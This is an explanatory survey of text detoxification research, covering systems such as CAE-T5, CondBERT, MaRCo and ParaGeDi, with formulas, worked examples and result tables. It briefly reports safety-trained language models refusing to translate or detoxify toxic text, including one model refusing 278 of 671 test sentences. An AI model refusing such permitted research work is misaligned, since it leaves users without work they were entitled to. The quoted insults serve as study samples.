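Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, made the exercise harder by using denoising. They dropped some words from each sentence, shuffled others, and trained the model to restore the original from the damaged copy and the style label. Suppose the damaged input is "Only an … would close the library on Saturdays". "Idiot" is a good guess for the gap if the label is "toxic", but something like "outsider" is more likely if the label is "civil". Because the label improves its guesses, the decoder learns which words go with which style without a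 classifier to judge its output. This exercise alone cannot teach it which civil word means the same as "idiot".

Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training separates style from content, as its designers intended. In their strongest setting, the discriminator had only the encoder's vectors to tell positive from negative reviews, and its accuracy fell to 51.9%, close to guessing. But a new classifier trained afterwards on the same vectors reached 85.2%, so the vectors still contained sentiment that the discriminator no longer detected. The team concluded that the encoder need not remove the old style as long as the decoder can overwrite it.

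To preserve content, they kept the round trip, which translation researchers call back-translation. Early in training, the middle version has lost nearly everything from the original, so the decoder learns to rely on the label, its only useful input. As the middle versions improve, the task becomes closer to real rewriting. The error is not backpropagated through the step that wrote the middle version, so the model gets no direct reward for putting a code word there.

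### CAE-T5

Laugier and colleagues applied this method to toxic comments, starting from a much stronger model, Google's encoder-decoder T5. The version they used has about 800 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. T5 had already been trained on a large body of general text, while the 2018 model started with random values and learned all its English from tweets or Reddit posts. The team called the resulting model CAE-T5, short for conditional auto-encoder T5.

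A control code tells the decoder which style to produce. It is simply the text "toxic: " or "civil: " at the start of the decoder's input. Training then minimises the sum of two losses. If x is a comment, a its style and a′ the other style, they are

L_denoise = −log p(x | η(x), a)

L_cycle = −log p(x | f(x, a′), a).

Here η(x) is a damaged copy of the comment in which 15% of the tokens are replaced, nine in ten of them by a blank and the rest by a random token. The term f(x, a′) is the current model's rewrite of the original comment in the other style.

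The cycle loss matters most when it starts from a civil comment, such as "The mayor's plan makes no sense". The model first writes a toxic version, perhaps "The mayor's plan is idiotic". It then receives this version with the code "civil: " and has to reproduce the original. This trains the model to detoxify, with a civil sentence by a real person as the correct answer. The generated toxic sentence may be clumsy, but it serves only as input. Starting from a toxic comment trains the opposite direction, which the finished product doesn't need, but this makes the generated insults more realistic.

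No classifier takes part in this training, although one did sort the comments beforehand.

The results depend heavily on the balance between the losses. Without a cycle loss, the model kept little of the original comment, and when the cycle loss had twice the weight of the denoising loss, it kept too much, including the toxicity. Laugier and colleagues settled on equal weights. They also removed the attention link between decoder and encoder, because with it the output barely differed from the input. Their decoder instead receives one vector for the whole comment and adds it to the vector of every token it processes. This keeps it from copying word by word, but it also loses details.

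The results look quite different from those of 2018. CAE-T5 turned "do you think any of those idiots vote?" into "do you think any of those people vote?", and "biased leftist trash article" into "biased leftist article". In a remark about a suggestion, it changed "is stupid" to "is not helpful". The replacements vary with the sentence instead of defaulting to "big", and pretraining probably explains much of the improvement. Some of CAE-T5's other rewrites, however, invented content or reversed the writer's opinion.

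### CAE-T5 against its rivals

Laugier and colleagues compared CAE-T5 with four other systems on toxic sentences from *Civil Comments*. One was the cross-alignment method of Shen and colleagues. Another, input masking, blanks out the words that contribute most to a comment's toxicity score. The other two were versions of the Style Transformer, which trains with a discriminator and has no pretraining.

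| System | Style accuracy | Similarity to the original | Perplexity | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-alignment | 94.0% | 38.4% | 11.8 | 0.313 |
| Input masking | 86.8% | 55.6% | 7.5 | 0.401 |
| Style Transformer (conditional) | 97.8% | 68.3% | 47.2 | 0.242 |
| Style Transformer (multi-class) | 98.8% | 67.9% | 64.0 | 0.219 |
| CAE-T5 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 5.2 | 0.466 |

CAE-T5 has the highest overall score but the lowest style accuracy, as the classifier still found one in four of its rewrites toxic. It leads only because the overall score includes perplexity. When style accuracy is multiplied by similarity alone, both Style Transformers score higher, at about 0.67 against 0.53. CAE-T5's perplexity of 5.2 is also lower than the 6.6 of real civil comments. Laugier and colleagues attribute this to the varied ways people bend the rules of written language, which the model only partly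 imitates. Beyond a certain point, lower perplexity therefore reflects more conventional wording rather than better writing.

CAE-T5 did best in the human evaluation, though it did not score well. Crowdworkers rated rewrites of 100 toxic comments without knowing which system had produced each one. A rewrite again counted as successful only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 on each of style, content and fluency.

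| System | Style | Content | Fluency | Overall quality | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-alignment | 2.98 | 1.89 | 2.32 | 1.81 | 6% |
| Input masking | 2.77 | 2.20 | 2.39 | 1.89 | 6% |
| Style Transformer (conditional) | 2.91 | 2.08 | 2.36 | 1.87 | 5% |
| Style Transformer (multi-class) | 2.93 | 2.10 | 2.42 | 1.93 | 5% |
| CAE-T5 | 2.72 | 2.63 | 3.06 | 2.52 | 13% |

CAE-T5 succeeded on only 13% of the comments, about twice the rate of its rivals. With a sample of 100, the exact ratio is uncertain, but CAE-T5 was clearly better on content and fluency. The Style Transformers came within about two points of it on the automatic similarity measure, but people rated them well below it on content. More surprisingly, systems with a style accuracy of 94% or more received style ratings below 3 out of 5 from people, barely above CAE-T5's.

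CAE-T5's advantage may come partly from its vocabulary. It builds words from pieces, so it can handle the rare words, names and misspellings common in news comments, while most of its rivals have a fixed list of words and treat everything else as unknown. Laugier and colleagues regard restaurant and business reviews as a fairer test. On those, CAE-T5 had a geometric mean of 0.293, compared with 0.292 for one Style Transformer and 0.330 for a system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones. The reinforcement learning system also kept much more of the content, with a similarity of 83.6% against 67.7% for CAE-T5. Compressing a whole sentence into one vector evidently loses content even in short, simple reviews.

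### What later work kept

Both models are now mainly of historical interest. *Text Detoxification* describes CAE-T5 and similar systems as preserving meaning too poorly for practical use. However, several of their components are still used, usually in systems built around a large language model.

One practice still in use is pairing real civil text with a machine-made input. *RT-SFT* (Liu and Koehn, 2026) needs only a collection of neutral sentences. It translates each one into Chinese and back into English, and separately into German and back, producing two blander versions with roughly the same meaning. It then trains Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, to turn each bland version into the original. At test time, the toxic sentence also goes through translation and back before the model rewrites it. The round trip is now between languages instead of styles, and it uses ordinary translation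 systems trained on hundreds of millions of sentence pairs, so their training doesn't reward leaving code words in the text.

On 150 toxic sentences with human-written neutral versions, the best variant reached a style accuracy of 93.5%, compared with 79.2% for the same model without this training but with five examples in its prompt. The best variant's wording was further from the human versions, with a BLEU score of 17.9 against 21.4. Returning the toxic sentences unchanged would have scored 20.0. Some of this is because BLEU rewards copying. Liu and Koehn acknowledge that the translation step also loses meaning. For toxic text, that step raised style accuracy by only one percentage point, less than the two points they treat as a meaningful difference.

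Generating the toxic half of each pair by machine, as the cycle loss does, remains difficult. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, had language models write toxic versions of neutral sentences and found that the models repeated a small set of insults. Detoxifiers trained on this text had joint scores up to 30% lower than those trained on toxic text written by people.

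Recent work also still uses the classifier, both to filter rewrites and to provide rewards. In *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026) work on readability and sentiment, not toxicity. For sentiment, they train a classifier on unmatched reviews sorted by star rating. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrites each review, and the classifier accepts or rejects the result. They discard a review after ten failures. They train a smaller model on the accepted pairs, then train it further with reinforcement learning, using the classifier's probability as part of the reward. A direct comparison of word embeddings in the input and output replaces the older back-transfer loss.

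*Text Detoxification* makes the same substitution for toxic text. Its model writes several rewrites of each toxic sentence, and each rewrite earns a reward of

R = λ × P(neutral) + similarity to the original,

where λ sets the weight of the classifier's verdict. Training favours the rewrites that beat the average for their sentence. Scoring similarity directly removes the incentive to leave a recoverable "big", because the model never has to find its way back. It also inherits the weakness of embedding similarity, which can be high for two sentences with opposite opinions.

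This reward needs no human rewrites, so training on it tests how well a modern model can learn from unmatched text. Without further training, Llama 3.1 8B had a joint score of 30.2 out of 100, partly because it refused 278 of the 671 test sentences. Training on the reward alone raised the score to 52.7 and cut the refusals to 99. Training first on a fifth of the available human-written pairs and then on the reward raised the score to 67.6, or to 69.6 when pairs with poor similarity were removed beforehand.

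## Replacing only the offensive words

CAE-T5 and competing models generate every word of the output, so any part of a comment can get lost or changed. A more cautious approach is to find the few offensive words, delete or replace them, and leave the rest alone. In "Only an idiot would close the library on Saturdays", a program could change the first three words and keep the last six exactly as written.

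### Deleting listed words

The oldest method deletes every word on a list. It comes closest to working when the offensive word only adds force. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "What a f\*\*k is this about?", which a person rewrote as "What is this about?" Even here, deleting the swear word would leave "What a is this about?" A German example in the paper means roughly "What a sh\*\*ty year", and the human version is "What a bad year". Deletion would leave "What a year", which could just as well be praise.

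Native speakers rarely detoxify a sentence by deletion alone. In *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, two annotators rewrote 701 toxic sentences in Tatar, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, and were told to change as little as possible. They deleted words without rewording anything in 60 sentences, reworded some or all of the text in 607, and did both in 34. Rewording could mean replacing a single word, so these figures are evidence against relying on deletion, but not against editing word by word.

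### Delete, Retrieve, Generate

Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, replaced the handmade list with statistics and added ways to fill the gaps. They worked on the sentiment of reviews and the style of image captions, not on toxicity. For every phrase *u* of up to four words, they calculate how strongly it marks a style *v*:

s(*u*, *v*) = (count of *u* in style *v* + λ) / (count of *u* in the other styles + λ).

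The constant λ, which they set to 1, prevents division by zero. A phrase is a marker if its score exceeds a threshold, which was 15 for restaurant and business reviews. Applied to toxic text with invented counts, the formula works like this:

| Word | Count in toxic text | Count in neutral text | Score | Marker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 900 | 9 | 901 / 10 = 90.1 | yes |
| trash | 300 | 60 | 301 / 61 = 4.9 | no |
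| library | 30 | 40 | 31 / 41 = 0.8 | no |

"Trash" stays in the text because people also use the word when writing about rubbish collection. A lower threshold would delete it when it is used as an insult, but also when it appears in complaints about bins. The formula uses raw counts, so the two collections of text need to be of similar size.

After deleting the markers, the program searches the other collection for a sentence with similar remaining words. Li and colleagues tested four ways to continue:

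- RetrieveOnly returns the sentence it found, unchanged.
- TemplateBased takes the markers from that sentence and puts them into the gaps.
- DeleteOnly skips the search and has a neural network write a new sentence from the remaining words and a label for the desired style.
- DeleteAndRetrieve gives the network the retrieved markers instead of the label.

The networks don't need matched pairs of sentences for training. DeleteOnly learns to reconstruct each sentence from its style label and the words that remain after deletion, and at test time the program switches the label. Given "we got some really slow and lazy service", DeleteOnly wrote "we got some great and quick service". For the same input, TemplateBased produced "we got some the service is always great and even better service".

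Human raters judged DeleteAndRetrieve successful on 29% of the restaurant and business reviews, compared with 14% for the best of three adversarial systems and 75% for human rewriters. Li and colleagues also checked their assumption that a few phrases carry the style. When people rewrote the same reviews, they changed 72% of the words that the method had marked as sentiment and kept 61% of those marked as content. Most of the content words they changed were unimportant, such as "whole" in "whole experience".

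Toxic text is a harder case. Positive reviews have typical words such as "great", but Dale and colleagues point out that no words are strong signs of a neutral style. A program that looks for neutral markers therefore finds more or less arbitrary ones. In their tests, TemplateBased turned "this whole article is bullsh\*t" into "this whole article is substantially". Its style accuracy was only 66%, compared with 93% for RetrieveOnly, but RetrieveOnly's average similarity to the original was 0.33, against 0.82 for TemplateBased.

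### Borrowing the structure of a civil sentence

Tran and colleagues filled the gaps without neutral markers by borrowing only the grammar of civil sentences. They took 12 million comments from two political forums on Reddit, r/The_Donald and r/politics, kept sentences of 5 to 20 words and sorted them with their list of offensive words. Their program works in four steps:

1. It labels each word with its part of speech and gives offensive words a label of their own. A search engine then finds the ten most similar sequences of labels among the non-offensive sentences.
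2. It places the original words in slots with the same part of speech, trying every arrangement. RoBERTa, a masked language model, fills the remaining slots with the likeliest words that are not on the list. The program puts the original sentence in front of the template to help RoBERTa choose words with a related meaning.
3. A small T5 model repairs the grammar and word order.
4. The program discards any candidate that contains a listed word. It picks the one with the best combination of BLEU, measured against the original, and perplexity.

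The repair step is necessary because replacing a word with another of the same part of speech can still produce a bad sentence. In the library comment, "library" can replace "idiot" because both are nouns, which gives "Only an library would close the …". To train the repair model, Tran and colleagues ran the first two steps on 60,000 harmless sentences. This produced 780,000 scrambled versions, each paired with its original as the correct answer.

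Three judges then rated 100 rewrites from each of four systems. A rewrite was successful if it contained no listed word and averaged at least 4 out of 5 for both content and grammar.

| System | BLEU with the original | Free of listed words | Perplexity | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 81.3 | 100% | 1,260 | not rated |
| Earlier mask-and-fill system | 49.7 | 65.5% | 799 | 18% |
| Without the repair step | 51.8 | 100% | 675 | 40% |
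| All four steps | 47.4 | 99.6% | 449 | 46% |

The repair step lowers BLEU slightly but makes the output much more fluent. The 46% success rate is much higher than CAE-T5's 13%, but the tests were very different. Nobody judged whether the rewrites were still offensive, so a rewrite like "a person of very limited intelligence" would have passed. The judges also never saw the output of plain deletion, so the study doesn't establish how much better the four steps are. The perplexity of the deletion output suggests they would have marked it down for grammar.

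### CondBERT

CondBERT, one of two systems that Dale and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces toxic words in place. It finds them with logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up one weight for each word in a sentence and converts the total into a probability of toxicity. The words with the highest weights are usually toxic. Dale and colleagues normalise the weights and use them as toxicity scores, which produces a graded word list without any manual work.

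The program then marks every word whose score is above a cut-off

t = max(0.2, highest word score / 2).

Suppose "idiot" scores 0.90, "silly" 0.30 and "stubborn" 0.12, and that all other words score below 0.05.

| Sentence | Highest score | Half of it | Cut-off | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a silly idiot would close the library | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | idiot |
| Only a silly person would close the library | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | silly |
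| Only a stubborn person would close the library | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.20 | nothing |

The minimum of 0.2 prevents needless changes to civil sentences. Halving the highest score stops the program from marking half the words in a very rude sentence. However, the program leaves "silly" unchanged when it appears next to "idiot". It would replace "silly" in a milder sentence, so a second pass would catch it.

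BERT then suggests substitutes. CondBERT leaves the original word in place instead of blanking it out, so that the suggestions reflect its meaning. To keep out new insults, CondBERT lowers the probability of every word with a positive toxicity weight. It ranks the remaining candidates by how similar their embeddings are to that of the original word. For "idiot", this should favour "amateur" over "passenger", but it can also favour a word with the opposite meaning, which turns the insult into a compliment.

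A substitute can be longer than one word. The program builds longer phrases piece by piece and scores each phrase by the harmonic mean of its probabilities. If "misguided" has a probability of 0.30 and "person", coming after it, 0.10, the phrase scores

2 / (1/0.30 + 1/0.10) = 0.15.

Multiplying the two probabilities would give 0.03, and every extra word would lower the score further, so single words would nearly always score highest. The harmonic mean doesn't penalise length in this way, but one very improbable word still pulls it down.

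CondBERT leaves more than 80% of the tokens unchanged. It turned "can someone please fix that crap?" into "can someone please fix that stuff?", a nearly ideal rewrite. In a comment predicting that Donald Trump would see someone as "a lightweight fool", it replaced "fool" with "world title contender", which fits the boxing sense of "lightweight" but doesn't fit the comment. CondBERT tied for the best joint score among the twelve systems that Dale and colleagues compared, yet all three annotators gave full marks on every criterion to only 14% of its rewrites.

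### MaRCo

CondBERT gives a word the same toxicity score in every sentence, so it can't detect an ordinary word that is offensive only in context. MaRCo, which Hallinan, Liu and colleagues present in *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo*, compares two language models instead. Both are copies of BART, a fairly small encoder-decoder that can fill in blanks. The "expert" was trained further on a million non-toxic comments from news sites, and the "anti-expert" on 100,000 openly toxic ones.

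MaRCo hides each word in turn, and both models estimate which words could fill the gap. If P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities from the expert and the anti-expert, their disagreement is

d = ½ Σ P⁺(x) log(P⁺(x) / P⁻(x)) + ½ Σ P⁻(x) log(P⁻(x) / P⁺(x)),

where the sums run over all possible words x. Suppose only "outsider" and "idiot" could fill the gap in "Only an … would close the library". If the expert gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the anti-expert 0.2 and 0.8, d is 0.83. At the position of "library", the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.4 from one model and 0.5 and 0.5 from the other, and d is only 0.02.

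MaRCo divides each d by the average for the sentence and blanks out every word with a result above 1.2. Because the threshold is relative, it will usually blank out something even in a civil sentence, so the next step has to be able to put harmless words back. For this, MaRCo uses a third copy of BART without the extra training. This base model receives the original sentence and tends to copy it, while the expert and the anti-expert receive the version with blanks. Each model gives every candidate word a score, and MaRCo combines them as

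z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻,

where z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores from the base model, the expert and the anti-expert. The settings for one of the test sets were α₁ = 1.5 and α₂ = 4.25. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Blank | Candidate | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | idiot | 6 | 1 | 3 | −5.25 |
| first | outsider | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| second | library | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
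| second | museum | 1 | 2 | 2 | −4.50 |

The base model scores the original word much higher at both blanks. At the first, the other two models' scores differ enough to outweigh the base model's, so "outsider" is chosen. At the second, they give both candidates the same scores, so the original word, "library", is restored.

Hallinan and colleagues tested MaRCo on three collections: quotations from a blog about everyday prejudice, posts from a Reddit forum on the same subject, and hate speech that people had written to fool a classifier. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the rewrites from 0 to 1.

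| Test set | Original | CondBERT | MaRCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog quotations | 0.272 | 0.148 | 0.141 |
| Reddit posts | 0.344 | 0.190 | 0.186 |
| Hate speech | 0.578 | 0.293 | 0.277 |

MaRCo's lead in Perspective scores is tiny, but Perspective is a poor measure for this purpose. It gave the original blog quotations an average toxicity score of only 0.272, although people had posted them as examples of offensive remarks. Crowdworkers who compared pairs of rewrites found a clearer difference. They chose MaRCo's as the less toxic 2.2 times as often as CondBERT's, and MaRCo's lead was larger on the two collections of subtle remarks.

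One of the Reddit posts reads "because ain't nobody got time to pick all that cotton", a racist reference to slavery that contains no offensive word. MaRCo changed the ending to "pick all that up", while CondBERT left "cotton" in place. All the systems had learned from the same kind of openly toxic comments, so Hallinan and colleagues attribute the difference to the language models' use of context.

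The crowdworkers judged toxicity and grammar but not whether a rewrite kept the meaning. MaRCo turned a complaint that there are "so many black people around" into one that there are "so many people around", which removes the racism but makes the complaint appear to be about crowds.

### Word lists in current systems

Word lists are still used because they need little computation and no training data. The PAN 2025 organisers included deletion as a baseline and compiled word lists for all fifteen languages, mostly from public sources. The table compares the joint scores that Dementieva and colleagues report for deletion in seven of these languages with the scores for copying the input unchanged.

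| Language | Words on the list | Copying | Deletion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 141,000 | 0.424 | 0.514 | 0.090 |
| Tatar | 15,600 | 0.510 | 0.573 | 0.063 |
| Ukrainian | 7,360 | 0.442 | 0.581 | 0.139 |
| English | 3,390 | 0.353 | 0.473 | 0.120 |
| German | 247 | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.014 |
| Amharic | 245 | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0 |
| Hindi | 133 | 0.417 | 0.480 | 0.063 |

A longer list doesn't guarantee a larger gain. The 133 Hindi entries helped as much as the 15,600 Tatar ones, presumably because the Hindi list includes the most common swear words.

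Deletion can beat some large language models on these scores. On the Tatar test set, *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* reports a joint score of 0.579 for deletion, 0.562 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.539 for GPT-5 Chat. Gemini Pro 2.5 scored 0.636 and the paper's own system 0.695. Deletion left more toxicity than GPT-5 Chat did but changed the sentences less. The choice of sentences may also have helped, since the organisers had found many of them using lists of toxic words. On the 701 newly collected Tatar sentences, deletion scored 0.585, below all four systems.

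Other systems use a list to guide a model. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) describes a PAN entry that puts tags around listed words before a language model rewrites the sentence. The team credits the tags with a clear improvement, but its system averaged 0.612 on the nine languages with training data, below the 0.675 of a baseline model without tags.

A word list can also be the only practical option. Agbeyangi (2026), in *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá*, built a system for these two widely spoken African languages that runs on an ordinary laptop. It uses 178 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences per language, checked by native speakers. A logistic regression classifies each sentence as toxic or not. If a toxic sentence exactly matches a stored one, the system returns the human rewrite. Otherwise, it uses a dictionary to replace individual words.

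Agbeyangi reports that the program successfully rewrote every toxic sentence it detected. This is weak evidence about new sentences, because the stored rewrites come from the same dataset. Detection also limits the program, since the classifier found only 60% of the toxic sentences in isiXhosa and 76% in Yorùbá. Its overall accuracy was 63% and 83%, respectively, where guessing would give about 50%.

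Some of the stored pairs do far more than replace words. In one pair, an isiXhosa threat meaning "I am going to hurt you" is rewritten as a neutral complaint meaning "I feel hurt by your words" or "by your actions". The threat contains no insult that a dictionary could list.

### Why lists fail

Inflection multiplies the number of entries a list needs. A Russian noun has up to twelve forms, one for each of six cases in the singular and plural, which helps to explain the 141,000 entries. In isiXhosa, a single word can contain what English expresses in a clause. One of Agbeyangi's toxic examples is "ongenangqondo", roughly "who has no sense", and its prefixes change with the noun it describes. A small dataset can't cover such variation. Agbeyangi's classifier associated "kwakho" with toxicity and "yakho" with civility, although both mean "your" and differ only in which nouns they go with.

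Matching parts of words catches more forms but damages innocent ones. A program that deletes "ass" wherever it occurs turns "classic" into "clic".

Misspellings cause similar trouble, and not all of them are deliberate. Tatar speakers often lack a Tatar keyboard and type similar-looking Russian letters instead, so the same insult can appear in two spellings. Yorùbá writers often leave out the accents that mark tone. Agbeyangi's program removes all accents before classifying a sentence, which makes the spellings match but also merges words that only the accents distinguish.

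Other writers disguise insults to get past filters. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) notes that most toxicity datasets contain only undisguised text. Its own dataset includes disguised versions of both toxic and neutral sentences, so a model can learn to restore the spelling as well as remove the insult. Training on it made models better at handling disguised text without making them worse at ordinary text.

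Even a correctly spelled word can have two meanings. Dale and colleagues' test set includes a sentence in British slang suggesting that someone have a cigarette and a cup of tea. The word for cigarette is also a slur against gay men, and CondBERT changed the suggestion to "smoke a great deal". CondBERT also made the opposite mistake, leaving a slur against disabled people in one of the hate speech examples, probably because the word was rare in its training data.

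Large language models can use the whole sentence to work out what a word means, but they rarely change only the offensive word. *AraDetox* (2026) measured how much eight detoxification systems, including several based on GPT, changed posts in Arabic. The rewrites were longer than the originals, and character-level modification rates exceeded 78%. The paper concludes that detoxifying Arabic means rewriting sentences rather than substituting words. However, the systems may have changed the posts more than detoxification required.

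## Steering a paraphrasing model away from toxic wording

Editing a sentence word by word preserves most of its content, but each new word has to fit the existing grammar. A paraphrasing model rewrites the whole sentence, so it can change the grammar too. It might also remove an insult without being steered to, because paraphrasing tends to weaken the writer's style.

### Whether paraphrasing is enough

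*Style Transfer Through Back-Translation* (2018) used this fading. Its system translated a sentence into another language and back to weaken signs of the writer's gender or political leaning, then generated a new version in the desired style. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, used a paraphraser for the same purpose and proposed the joint score J to evaluate the results. They trained the paraphraser on 75,000 sentence pairs, chosen from 50 million because the sentences in each pair had similar meanings but shared few words. They then trained a separate model for each style to turn paraphrases back into the original sentences. To make a line of Shakespeare read like a tweet, their system, STRAP, paraphrases the line and passes the result to the Twitter model. On formal and informal English, STRAP reached a J of 0.46,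 against 0.20 for the better of two earlier systems.

Dale and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing or round-trip translation removes insults. They ran 10,000 toxic sentences through a paraphraser based on T5. They also used Google Translate to translate the sentences into another language and back, using either French or Igbo, a Nigerian language with much less training data. A toxicity classifier rated 15% of the paraphrases as non-toxic, compared with 6% of the sentences translated through French and 37% of those translated through Igbo. Translating through Igbo removed more of the insults than translating through French, but the results were much less similar to the originals (0.68, compared with 0.91) and much less fluent (0.57, compared with 0.81).

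This makes sense, because an insult is part of what the writer said. A paraphraser can replace "u" with "you" without changing the meaning, but not "idiot" with "person". STRAP did only somewhat better than the plain paraphraser, at 29%. Its model for civil text was trained on paraphrases of civil sentences, so its training data probably contained few insults like those that survived the first step.

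Later work on translation treats lost insults as errors. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) develops prompts that help language models keep offensive wording when translating Singapore's colloquial English into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Safety-trained language models can also fail by refusing to translate toxic text. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) reduced such refusals by training Llama 3.1 8B further on translation. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) found that four current translation models added toxicity to at most 1.1% of harmless sentences, but this test does not measure how often they remove insults.

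### How ParaGeDi chooses words

Since a paraphraser does not remove insults reliably, Dale and colleagues added a second model that steers it towards neutral words, and called the combination ParaGeDi. The steering method comes from *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), which used it to make language models produce less toxic text.

A paraphraser writes one token at a time. To steer it, a program needs to know, for every token that could come next, how likely the resulting text is to be neutral. An ordinary classifier would have to process the text once for each candidate, and there are tens of thousands of candidates. Krause and colleagues instead use a small language model trained on sentences with a style label at the start. With the label "neutral", the model gives the probability of every possible next token in one pass, and with the label "toxic" it does so again. If both styles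 are equally common, Bayes' rule turns these figures into the probability that the text is neutral:

P(neutral | y₁…yₜ) = P(y₁…yₜ | neutral) / [P(y₁…yₜ | neutral) + P(y₁…yₜ | toxic)].

The method therefore needs two passes instead of tens of thousands. Comparing the two labels also cancels out what the styles have in common. For example, a model trained on film reviews gives words like "cinematic" a high probability whether the label is "positive" or "negative", so the comparison does not make them more likely to be chosen.

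ParaGeDi multiplies this probability, raised to a power *w*, by the paraphraser's own probability for the next token:

P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x, neutral) ∝ P_para(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x) × P(neutral | y₁…yₜ)^w.

Here x is the toxic original, and ∝ means the program rescales the products so they add up to 1. Values of *w* above 1 make the steering stronger.

Suppose the paraphraser has written "Closing the library on Saturdays is" and only "idiotic" or "unwise" can follow. The text so far is equally likely in both styles. The style model gives "idiotic" a probability of 0.003 with the neutral label and 0.007 with the toxic one, so the chance that the text is neutral is 0.003 / 0.010 = 0.30. For "unwise", the figures are 0.009 and 0.001, which gives 0.90. With these invented numbers, the choice depends on *w*:

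| Next word | Paraphraser | Chance of being neutral | Product at w = 1 | Rescaled | Product at w = 2 | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiotic | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.240 | 0.57 | 0.072 | 0.31 |
| unwise | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.43 | 0.162 | 0.69 |

At *w* = 1, the insult is still more probable than "unwise" because the paraphraser alone gives it a much higher probability. At *w* = 2, "unwise" becomes the more probable word.

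The steering term depends only on the new text, although in theory it should also depend on the original. Dale and colleagues accept this approximation because it lets them train the two models separately. The paraphraser can train on any pairs of sentences with the same meaning, toxic or not, and the style model can train on unpaired toxic and neutral sentences. The two models only have to share a vocabulary, so the team changed the vocabulary of the style model, a version of GPT-2, to match that of the paraphraser, T5.

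The style model learns by minimising

L = λL_D + (1 − λ)L_G.

L_G is low when the model predicts the next token well from the label and the preceding text, and L_D is low when it assigns each sentence the right label. The weight λ sets the balance between them.

### Limits on the steering

Strong steering can favour pleasant words that change the meaning. Suppose the paraphraser is completing "Closing the library on Saturdays is a … decision" and gives "bad" a probability of 0.50 and "popular" 0.40. Criticism is more common than praise in toxic comments, so the style model might give the sentence a 0.70 probability of being neutral with "bad" and 0.95 with "popular". At *w* = 2, each word's first probability is multiplied by the square of its second, which gives 0.245 for "bad" and 0.361 for "popular", so the rewrite turns the complaint into praise.

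ParaGeDi therefore caps the neutral probability at a value *u*. With a cap of 0.60, both words get the same factor, 0.36, and "bad" scores higher, at 0.180 against 0.144. "Idiotic", at 0.30, is below the cap, so it still gets its full penalty. The cap thus steers the model away from toxic words rather than towards polite ones. When Dale and colleagues removed it, the model began to generate made-up content.

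ParaGeDi also adjusts for tokens that are improbable in either style. A nonsense token might have a probability of one in a million with the neutral label and one in a hundred million with the toxic label, which would make it look 99% neutral. ParaGeDi adds a small constant to both probabilities. If the constant is 0.0001, the token looks only about 50% neutral and loses its advantage.

The program uses beam search, which keeps the ten most promising partial sentences at each step and ends with ten complete rewrites. It then uses a toxicity classifier to pick the least toxic one.

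### The comparison of twelve systems

Dale and colleagues took their 10,000 test sentences from Jigsaw's collection of Wikipedia comments, choosing the ones their classifier scored as most toxic. The test therefore favours systems that handle open rudeness well.

| System | Method | Style | Content | Fluency | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondBERT | replaces toxic words using BERT | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
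| ParaGeDi | steers a paraphraser | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Mask&Infill | blanks out style words and fills the gaps | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| TemplateBased | inserts words from a similar civil sentence | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| RetrieveOnly | returns a similar civil sentence | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| DLSM | trains a network from scratch | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | learns from 200 human-written pairs | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
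| STRAP | paraphrases, then adds a civil style | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Google Translate | translates into Igbo and back | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| T5 paraphraser | paraphrases without steering | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| SST | trains a network from scratch | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Google Translate | translates into French and back | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

The template methods of 2018 beat several more advanced networks, mainly because most of their output is text that people wrote. The decoders of DLSM and SST learned to generate English from a fairly small collection of comments, and much of their output was ungrammatical. The toxicity classifier rated 80% of SST's sentences as non-toxic, but SST's fluency of 0.12 reduced its J to 0.05.

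The template methods are not useful despite their higher J. Dale and colleagues found that RetrieveOnly almost never preserved the meaning, yet its J of 0.26 is well above STRAP's. Mask&Infill came third even though it replaced nearly every toxic word with "compelling", as in "can someone please fix that compelling?" This resembles the 2018 model's use of "big", although Mask&Infill has no round trip that would reward a code word. The researchers suspect that Mask&Infill had learned "compelling" as a marker of neutral style.

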